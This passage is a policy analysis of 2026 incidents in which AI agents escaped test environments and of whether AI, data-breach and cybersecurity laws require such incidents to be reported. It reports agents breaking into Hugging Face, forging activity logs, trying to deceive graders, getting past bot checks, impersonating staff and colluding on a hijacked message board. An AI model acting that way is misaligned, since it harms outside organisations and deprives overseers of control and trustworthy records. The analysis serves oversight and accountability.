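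Even routine tasks can cause trouble when agents work on the live internet. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case in which agents running public benchmarks, or standard tests, tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to exclude bots. Transluce did not establish that any attempt to get past the checks succeeded. Read-only access does not fully prevent such problems, because agents limited to it still left about 18,000 posts on public sites, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

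These differences are a reason to use the least open design that can answer the operator's question. A hacking test can usually run in a full simulation, while a test of web research needs at least a copy of the web. Live access is hardest to avoid when the operator wants to know how an agent handles current services that change in response to its actions.

### Consent, monitoring and reporting

After the October tests, Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators, which Neely summarises as informed consent before testing, active monitoring during it, and full reporting afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, and says the agents accessed no private data.

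The consent standard would rule out many live tests if it applied to every website an agent might open. A more practical standard would let an agent read public pages but require its operator to seek permission before allowing anything more, such as probing for weaknesses, creating accounts or contacting staff.

Requiring consent offers no protection when the operator does not expect its agent to leave the environment. Before their July incidents, neither OpenAI nor Irregular would have known whom to ask for permission. The monitoring and reporting standards would still apply in such cases, and monitoring is the one that would most clearly have helped at UK AISI.

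### What a bounded test can support

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a method for deciding how much to conclude from a test in a restricted environment. The authors work at Fujitsu's European research arm. Most of their examples concern machines such as robots and cars, but one covers software agents. They use "sandbox" to mean the whole experiment, including its monitors, its means of intervening and the records it leaves.

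They separate what happened in the test from what somebody wants to conclude about real use. The step from one to the other depends on six kinds of assumption:

- Fidelity: how closely the environment resembles the real setting.
- Coverage: which situations the test included.
- Observability: what the monitors could see.
- Containment: how much harm the agent could do during the test.
- Transfer: whether the results should hold elsewhere.
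- Governance: who reviews the records and how they enter the decision.

The paper then grades the evidence on 15 more detailed dimensions as absent, weak, moderate or strong. For a claim *D*, a reviewer picks the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the claim. The claim can have no more support than the lowest grade among them, *L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), where *e*(*d*) is the grade for dimension *d*. If that grade is low because nobody has compared the simulation with a real network, thousands of extra runs cannot raise the limit.

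In one worked example, agents are tested on simulated websites and tools. Complete records can give strong evidence that an agent finished its tasks with those tools. The claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts also needs evidence that permission controls can contain an agent with real authority. The example includes no such evidence, so support for the safety claim is "absent", however high the agent's score.

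Under this method, good records from a sealed hacking test could strongly support the claim that an agent stole data from the simulated company. If the agent failed, the claim that it could not break into a real company would also depend on whether the simulation resembled real networks and gave the agent the resources an attacker would have. Weak evidence on either point would leave that claim weakly supported.

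The method's answer depends on which dimensions the reviewer chooses, and the grades are judgments. Singh and colleagues report no new experiments, and they warn that strong grades throughout would not prove a system safe. The lowest-grade rule still helps reviewers avoid the common mistake of overlooking the one thing nobody tested because many runs succeeded.

### Who could certify an environment

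NPR reports that external evaluators work without a uniform set of rules and often depend on the companies they assess. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. An auditor could inspect test environments, but without a common standard, each would have to decide what counts as adequate.

Government agencies could write that standard, since NIST, NSA and CISA already publish guidance and UK AISI publishes advice on sandboxes. UK AISI also runs evaluations, so someone else would have to inspect its environments. It intends to have METR independently review its July incident.

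Evaluators could also set the standard themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. More than 100 signatories of its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) call on frontier AI companies to use evaluators that the companies neither own nor govern, and whose payment does not depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 fails to catch recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. A certifier would face the same pressures, because it must be free to fail an organisation that might hire it again. It would also need technical skill, since even an independent evaluator can leave a network connection open.

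Neely suggests that private bodies may come first. He cites Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers, and Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices. Insurers had a reason to pay because they bore the losses from wrecks and fires. Insurers today have less reason to inspect AI tests while known losses are small, unless operators start buying insurance against claims from outsiders.

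A certificate should cover a particular configuration and lapse when that configuration changes. It could also have grades, as biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles. Singh and colleagues reserve "certification" for formal attestation by a third party. They distinguish it from taking part in a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement for supervised trials that the EU AI Act provides for. Taking part in a sandbox does not show that the technical controls work.

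The main reason to make a standard compulsory is that outsiders bear some of the risk of a test but have no say in how it is run. Common practice has not protected them. UK AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters were common in frontier AI evaluations, and OpenAI accepts that standards for test environments need to evolve. A compulsory minimum would also stop operators from gaining an advantage by spending less on containment.

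Opponents can reply that a detailed rule would soon go out of date, as UK AISI's own judgment of acceptable risk did. Certification would take a larger share of small evaluators' budgets and might leave fewer outsiders able to check the large developers. A complete ban on live access could also leave dangerous behaviour undetected until after release, when more people would be exposed to it.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It could apply only to tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and require either proof that the network is closed or a written reason for opening it, together with live monitoring. Operators could still choose their own sandbox software. But the rule would not have covered the false police tip or the visa forms, because neither came from a hacking test.

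## Do today's AI laws require such incidents to be reported?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed an AI law that requires companies to report serious incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only the Californian and European laws applied. California officials said that the state's law did not require the break-in to be reported. OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, but it may have done so as a precaution rather than because the law required it.

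### The three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's rewritten RAISE Act became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

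The table is based on AGORA's unofficial copy of the California statute (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. The Illinois definitions come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the Illinois effective date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

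| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers: anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | The same as California |
| Critical safety incidents | (1) Access to, changes to or copying of a model's weights without authority, leading to death or injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; (3) loss of control of a model, leading to death or injury; (4) a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | The same |
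| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
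| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Required content | Date; why the event qualifies; a short description; whether it involved internal use of the model | The same | Date, reasons and short description; the state's reporting form must also cover internal use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
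| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

All frontier developers have to report, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined under the law for failing to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic are well above that threshold.

An outside evaluator such as Irregular has no duty under these laws unless it trains frontier models itself. The developer has to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its models, so Anthropic would have to report one involving its models in Irregular's environment once it found out.

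The computing threshold leaves out smaller models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that such a threshold cannot account for agents, whose risk also depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They cite University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the known 2026 incidents went unreported, because large developers had trained the models involved.

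None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. The reports go to state bodies and are exempt from public records laws. The public will get only annual summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since each state must accept reports from members of the public, but officials are only required to review reports from developers.

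A developer could also comply with a one-paragraph report that doesn't explain the cause, list the affected organisations or describe any repair.

### Incidents that require injury or mass damage

Most of the definition depends on serious harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

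Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and no known estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. The agents escaped OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, but the law makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to theft of a model's weights, so if an agent copied a frontier model to a server abroad and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under that heading.

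California's legislature chose this narrow scope. Amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories of incidents to those that result in actual harm, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Deception of the developer, which requires no injury, is therefore the only category that could cover the Hugging Face incident. All of its elements must be present, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each one in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They published in July, before OpenAI and METR released their detailed findings, so some of their doubts can now be revisited.

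### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its evaluation with stolen information after bypassing its restrictions. They also considered a more innocent explanation, that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. No public information at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

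The later evidence makes deception more likely. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI has also acknowledged attempts to deceive its automated graders.

But the law covers only deception meant to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", and a program that scores answers may be neither. The definition might therefore not cover an agent that forged a log to get a better score, though it would cover one that forged the same log to hide its internet access from staff. Investigators would need to establish which records the agents falsified, what OpenAI used them for, and what the agents wrote about why they did it.

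OpenAI says the attempts it observed failed, but their failure may not matter legally. The statutes refer to a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert controls. This wording seems to describe an aim, so a failed attempt could be enough.

Other parts of the attack are poor evidence for the deception element. An agent that exploits a flaw in a package store gets around a control without misleading anybody. The stolen credentials may have caused Hugging Face's systems to misidentify who was logging in, but this element requires deception of the developer.

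### Was the evaluation designed to elicit the deception?

A developer does not have to report that a model deceived it during a test built to check for deception. Without this exception, routine safety research would produce many reports of behaviour that researchers had deliberately provoked.

Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met because, as far as they knew, nobody had designed ExploitGym to elicit an attack on a real company. The same reasoning applies to forged logs and the message board.

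The statutes concern the developer's own security controls, whereas ExploitGym concerned the targets' controls. This weakens the argument a developer could make that the exception applies because a hacking test is meant to elicit the defeat of security controls. The exception would apply if the written test plan listed deception of OpenAI's monitors among the behaviours to measure.

SB 53's exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the particular deceptive behaviour. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which implies a broader exception. If every evaluation were exempt, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during testing.

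### Did the incident demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes an AI system more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. The incident caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. They see only a distant connection between it and an event that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property.

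But the incident arguably did have to be reported. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. The statutes also require only that the model's conduct demonstrate a greater risk, so the small damage at Hugging Face does not settle the question. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, and the consequences could have been much worse if they had targeted a hospital or a power company.

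None of the laws sets a baseline for measuring the increase in risk or defines how large a "material" increase is. The best evidence would probably be OpenAI's own risk assessments from before and after the attack. If OpenAI raised its estimate of the risk because of the incident, it could hardly argue that the incident showed no increase. If its earlier assessment already assumed that the models could do what they did, the incident may have only confirmed a known risk.

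On the public evidence, the evaluation element is probably met and the deception element may well be. The catastrophic risk element remains doubtful, and the duty to report applies only if every element is met.

Arnold and Llerena object to making a simple report depend on such a test. A developer may not know whether an agent was deceptive, or what its conduct implies about future danger, until after a long investigation, yet one purpose of reporting is to reveal such information. New York and Illinois reduce this problem a little because a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72-hour period, though the belief must still cover every element. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the reasonable-belief standard as a protection that California's law lacks.

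### What California officials concluded

At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR published its evidence about the agents' conduct 16 days later. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it leaves unclear which element of a reportable incident was missing.

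The office's opinion may not be final, because only the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for a penalty, and a court would then interpret the statute. Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. If he concluded that the incident was reportable, he would next have to establish when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, so a 15-day reporting period starting then would have ended on 4 August. The period could have started earlier if OpenAI's staff had already found reportable deception among the warnings of May and June.

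OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, well within 15 days of linking itself to the incident. But a public announcement is not a report to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 has no exception for incidents a company has already made public.

Most of the other 2026 cases fit the deception category less well. The British institute's agent and the model behind the false police tip misled outsiders rather than the developer. At Irregular, the internet connection was already open, so the Claude models had no need to deceive Anthropic to reach it. OpenAI's agents reached US government sites during training, so the exception for evaluations would not apply, but the known deception involved the websites' bot checks. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

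California can also learn about some dangers without an incident report. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they respond to critical safety incidents and manage the risk that a model will get around oversight. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its framework or misleads the public about following it. A developer could therefore violate the law in how it handles an incident that it did not have to report.

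### The European duty

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". They must report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

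Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much lower than the one in the American laws, since serious harm to one person is enough and property damage does not have to reach $1 billion. But the Act still requires actual harm, so a near miss does not count.

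The Act does not define "undue delay" as a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show that they comply with the Act, gives specific deadlines for an initial report. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
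| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadlines also apply when the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. A company that has not signed must still report without undue delay, but has no fixed deadline.

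The Act's list of harmful results does not mention cybersecurity breaches, although the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them. On a strict reading of the Act, the break-in at Hugging Face would count only if it led to one of the listed results, such as serious harm to property. Lawyers could disagree about whether copying private code or gaining administrative access is such harm. The case for reporting is much stronger under the Code, because the agents carried out a cyberattack. A five-day deadline starting on 20 July would have expired on 25 July.

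### Models that are not yet on the market

It is uncertain whether the European duty covers an unreleased model. The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If these exclusions apply, the Act would not require a company to report an incident caused entirely by an unreleased research model.

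The Code supports the opposite reading, because its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the main training run, long before any release. The texts could be reconciled if a company's duties, once it sells a model, extend to what happened during that model's development, but this would still leave out a model that never reaches the market. The Act's exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might matter when an operator deliberately gives agents access to the live internet.

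The Hugging Face incident is a mixed case, because the agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Whether the reporting duty applied depends partly on whether GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time and how much it contributed to the break-in. Even with those facts, it would remain unclear whether the duty covers incidents involving only unreleased models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends expressly covering training, evaluation and internal use, which suggests that the existing rules do not reliably do so.

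### What OpenAI told the EU

GovAI, a research organisation, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The date and contents of the notice are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

OpenAI also filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring of 2026 and turned into a message board for other agents. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the filing on 7 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He said companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intended to take. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that he would not say when OpenAI filed it.

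It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI reported late without knowing when it learned of the takeover and when it filed its report. If it knew in the spring and reported only in September, the delay would be hard to describe as anything but undue. If it discovered the takeover in August while reviewing old records, it may have reported promptly.

OpenAI's filings do not prove that the law required it to report either incident. The Commission has published a reporting template and, as act legal notes, says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it easier for a company to report an incident without first settling whether the law requires it.

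The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can now request information and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, that could far exceed California's $1 million maximum. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine over either incident. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

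### Enforcement and amendment up to December 2026

California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group wanted a stronger law, but events have so far supported its criticism. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

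*Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable to the law. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the report on 10 November, with Scott Singer as lead writer and Marta Ziosi among the other contributors. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step that trusts companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. It also says that California will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how to sort the reports it receives.

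The people who produced the report know the subject well, but some now have a stake in it. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

The definition of a critical safety incident in SB 53 appears to be unchanged since the attack. OpenAI has publicly called for a stronger law, according to Mission Local. The governor's office told the site that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the annual review required by the law does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature can change the incident definition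 at any time.

New York has more flexibility because its new office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. The office might therefore be able to ask for much fuller reports without new legislation, but whether it could require reports of events outside the Act's definition of a critical safety incident is less clear. Illinois will check compliance more closely than California does, because SB 315 requires large developers to have independent audits.

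All three states also let federal rules replace their own reporting requirements. In California and New York, the state office can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, if the federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Illinois also requires the federal document to impose independent audits. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would not meet that condition.

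### The United Kingdom and Australia

Neither the United Kingdom nor Australia appears to have an AI law that requires developers to report such incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute publicly disclosed its July incident, and OpenAI notified Services Australia, without a duty under such a law. A British or Australian organisation whose systems an agent enters must therefore rely on the operator's goodwill, or on general data protection and cybersecurity laws.

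## Do data-breach, cybersecurity and securities laws fill the gaps?

Data-breach and cybersecurity laws apply to an intrusion whether a person or an AI agent carried it out, so they cover some events that the AI laws do not. However, they mostly place the duty to report on the organisation whose systems the agent entered. The agent's operator may have no duty to report, even if it knows what happened and the organisation does not. According to a September 2026 article on CNA, a US company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if the behaviour does not involve a data breach, affect investors, harm consumers or trigger an industry-specific rule.

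### The rules and their deadlines

The table covers six sets of rules. *Initial Guidance On Responding To The SitusAMC Data Breach* (McNicholas, 2025) is the source for most of the American entries and for the 72-hour deadline in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Britain has largely kept. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) is the source for the entry on CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive that member states apply through national laws.

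| Rule | Trigger | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Unauthorised access to certain kinds of personal information | The organisation that owns the data | The people concerned and, often, the state's attorney general | Varies; 30 days from discovery in Washington state |
| GDPR | A security breach affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data | The data protection authority; also the people concerned if the risk to them is high | 72 hours after becoming aware, for the authority |
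| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The public company that suffered it | The public, through a filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
| US bank rule | An incident that materially disrupts the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to | The bank | Its main federal regulator | 36 hours after determining that such an incident occurred |
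| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | Most larger companies in 16 critical sectors | CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing the incident occurred; 24 hours after a payment |
| NIS2 | An incident with a significant impact on the organisation's services | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | The national cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |

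Whether US state breach laws and the GDPR apply depends on what kind of data the agent reached. The GDPR protects any information about an identifiable person, and it covers altering data as well as reading it. State laws usually protect a person's name only in combination with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number. An agent that copied a list of customers' names and purchases might therefore trigger the GDPR but not a state law.

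The SEC rule covers incidents that affect the reporting company's own systems or information. Alphabet, Google's parent, would not have to file under it merely because a Gemini model entered other companies' systems. OpenAI was still privately held when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the rule did not apply to it.

The bank rule depends on disruption. A bank would have to tell its regulator within 36 hours if an agent stopped it from processing payments, but probably not if the agent only read a few files and left everything running. Other industries have their own deadlines. Defence contractors with security clearance, for example, have 72 hours to report cyber incidents to the Department of War, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

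CIRCIA would apply much more widely. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). But CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for a final rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was continuing as of 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

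Information technology is one of CIRCIA's 16 sectors, so the rule may cover AI developers as well as the companies their agents enter. That could matter when an agent damages its operator's own systems before reaching another organisation's. OpenAI's agents took administrator-level control of an internal package store before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI might have to report a similar event under CIRCIA if CISA decided that the agents had acted "without lawful authority" and that the effect was substantial. The report would go to CISA, which could warn others, but OpenAI would not have to notify the company that was attacked.

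In the 2024 proposal, the rule's phrase "significant third-party compromise" means that an intruder got into the reporting organisation through one of its suppliers. The phrase would therefore not cover that company, although it sounds as if it would.

Under NIS2, an incident can be significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or considerable harm to others, which is a lower threshold than the actual harm that the EU AI Act requires. But the incident has to affect the reporting organisation's own services. A European cloud company that found an agent in its servers might have to send a warning within 24 hours, while the developer running the agent would have no matching duty under the directive.

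### The operator knows, but the victim reports

Under every rule in the table, the first deadline for reporting an intrusion starts when the reporting organisation learns of it or reaches a conclusion about it, so an organisation that never notices an intrusion doesn't have to report it. Even organisations looking for ordinary criminals can take months to notice one. *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report* (Dissent, 2020) quotes the state's finding that the average life cycle of a breach rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 days in 2019, largely because of slower discovery.

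An operator's silence can therefore delay reporting under several laws at once. Suppose an operator discovers that its agent copied customer records from a company in France, and tells the company 60 days later. The company then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If it takes the full 72 hours, it meets its deadline, but the authority learns of the breach 63 days after the operator did.

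Breach laws already address a similar problem between companies and their suppliers. As McNicholas explains, a supplier that suffers a breach must tell the organisation that owns the data, often immediately, and the owner must then notify the people concerned. For example, SitusAMC, which processes property finance data for other companies, announced on 22 November 2025 that an incident ten days earlier had affected some of its clients' data. Its clients then had to work out whom to notify.

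A supplier's duty to tell its client about a data breach is the closest existing model for a duty on AI operators, because it makes the organisation that knows about the breach inform the one that has to act on it. But a supplier holds its client's data under a contract, while an operator usually has no relationship with a company whose systems its agent enters by accident.

The Gemini breaches of May 2026 involved even more parties. According to Mondaq, they also happened during a test that Irregular, the outside evaluator Anthropic used, was running. The target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and somebody had left the internet connection open. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google says all three companies received notice. Breach laws give no clear answer to Mondaq's question of who owed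 them that notice. Irregular ran the test and Google developed the model, but neither was a supplier holding the three companies' data.

Having a copy of another company's data does not clearly oblige an agent's operator to report the breach under the GDPR. The operator often has a copy because whatever an agent reads normally ends up in its transcript. Keeping that copy could make the operator responsible for the personal data in it, but the duty to report covers security failures affecting data that an organisation is already responsible for, and here the failure happened at the other company. The operator would more clearly have to report if somebody later stole the transcripts.

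US regulators can still act against an operator that misleads the public. CNA notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could pursue a company suspected of concealing known security weaknesses in its AI systems. That gives operators a reason not to make false claims about an incident, but does not clearly require them to tell the affected organisation.

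### An agent reads 600 rows

Suppose an agent leaves a test environment and reads 600 rows of a Washington state company's database. The company doesn't notice, but the agent's operator finds the rows in a transcript the next day.

In one version of the example, each row contains the name and unencrypted Social Security number of a different Washington resident. In the other, the rows contain maintenance records for factory machines and mention no people. None of the rules in the table below requires the operator to tell the company in either version. The table shows what the company would have to do once it found out.

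| Rule | Rows with personal data | Rows about machines |
|---|---|---|
| Washington breach law | Notify the 600 residents and the attorney general within 30 days | Nothing |
| GDPR | Nothing, unless the GDPR also covers the company's use of this data | Nothing |
| SEC rule | File only if the company is public and the incident is material, which is unlikely for 600 rows | The same test; valuable trade secrets could make the incident material |
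| US bank rule | Nothing, because the company is not a bank | Nothing |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Report only if the company is covered and the loss of confidentiality is substantial, which is doubtful | The same |
| NIS2 | Nothing, unless the company also provides covered services in the EU and the incident significantly affects them | The same |

The number of rows also affects whom the company must notify. *Data Breach Notifications Affecting Washington Residents*, a state dataset, explains that organisations must notify the attorney general when a breach compromises the personal information of more than 500 residents. With 400 rows, the company would have to notify only the residents.

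The company might not have to notify even them. Constangy, a law firm, lists an exception for breaches that are not reasonably likely to put consumers at risk of harm. The company could argue that a known AI developer had read the data by accident and deleted its copy. This argument would be reasonable if the rows never left the operator's transcripts, but much weaker if the agent had posted them elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did with public data from the SEC. The company would have to rely on the operator's account to know which had happened.

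Breach laws were written mainly to protect the people described in the data, so when the rows concern only machines, probably nobody has to disclose anything. But the company needs to know about the weakness whatever the database contains, because the agent used the same weakness in both cases and a criminal could use it the following week.

### Spain's first notice about an AI agent

In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority announced that it had received its first notice of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026) reports that the agent searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in and then, by itself, looked for flaws in the application. The agent was able to open invoices and change personal data. The authority did not name the affected organisation or the language model.

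In its announcement, the authority cautioned that it had yet to analyse the information, which was the affected organisation's own account. It added that one notice could not establish a trend, and that the use of a well-known model did not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider. The authority's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, discussed the case in a blog post on 14 September, according to IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España*.

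The authority said that a third party appeared to have used the agent as a tool for the attack. If so, the agent was doing what its operator wanted, and this was not a control incident like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The case shows that a regulator can learn of an agent's actions through the GDPR when the affected organisation notices them. But the GDPR does not require that organisation to inform the model's provider, which might be able to identify the attacker's account and close it.

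Regulators may also receive few notices that mention AI, even if attacks involving AI agents become common. A GDPR notice must describe the nature of the breach, but the regulation does not specifically require it to say whether an AI agent was involved. Mondaq suggests that organisations may worry that mentioning an agent would invite closer scrutiny of their own security. Many organisations will also be unable to tell an agent from a person or an ordinary program.

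### Washington's proposal

On 9 November 2026 the office of Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, recommended a new disclosure rule in its annual report on data breaches. Businesses and organisations that use AI would have to tell residents if an AI agent gained access to their personal information without authorisation, according to Riley (2026) in the legal news service Law360. The proposal is not yet law, and the state lawmakers it is addressed to begin their next regular session in January 2027.

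The recommendation could apply when a company's own agent opens customer records that the agent had no permission to use, which existing law may not clearly cover. Washington State's breach statute for public agencies excludes information that an agency's "employee or agent" acquires in good faith for the agency's purposes, and the state's law for businesses has a similar exception. "Agent" here traditionally means a person or organisation authorised to act for another. A company might argue that the exception also covers its AI system, and an express rule would prevent that argument.

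It could also apply to an operator whose agent enters somebody else's database, since that operator is an organisation using AI. Such a law would close part of the gap in the 600-row example, because the operator would have to act as soon as it found the names in its transcripts. But the operator might not know how to contact the residents, and a letter from an unfamiliar AI company could look like fraud. It would be more practical to require the operator to first tell the company whose database was entered, and let that company contact its customers.

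Either version would exclude the machine records, because the proposal covers only personal information. Brown also wants to widen the definition of personal information. KIRO 7's *Data breaches hit Washington 197 times in latest attorney general report* (2026) lists proposed additions including precise location data, tribal identification numbers and the last four digits of a Social Security number when combined with a name.

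### Evidence on whether breach laws work

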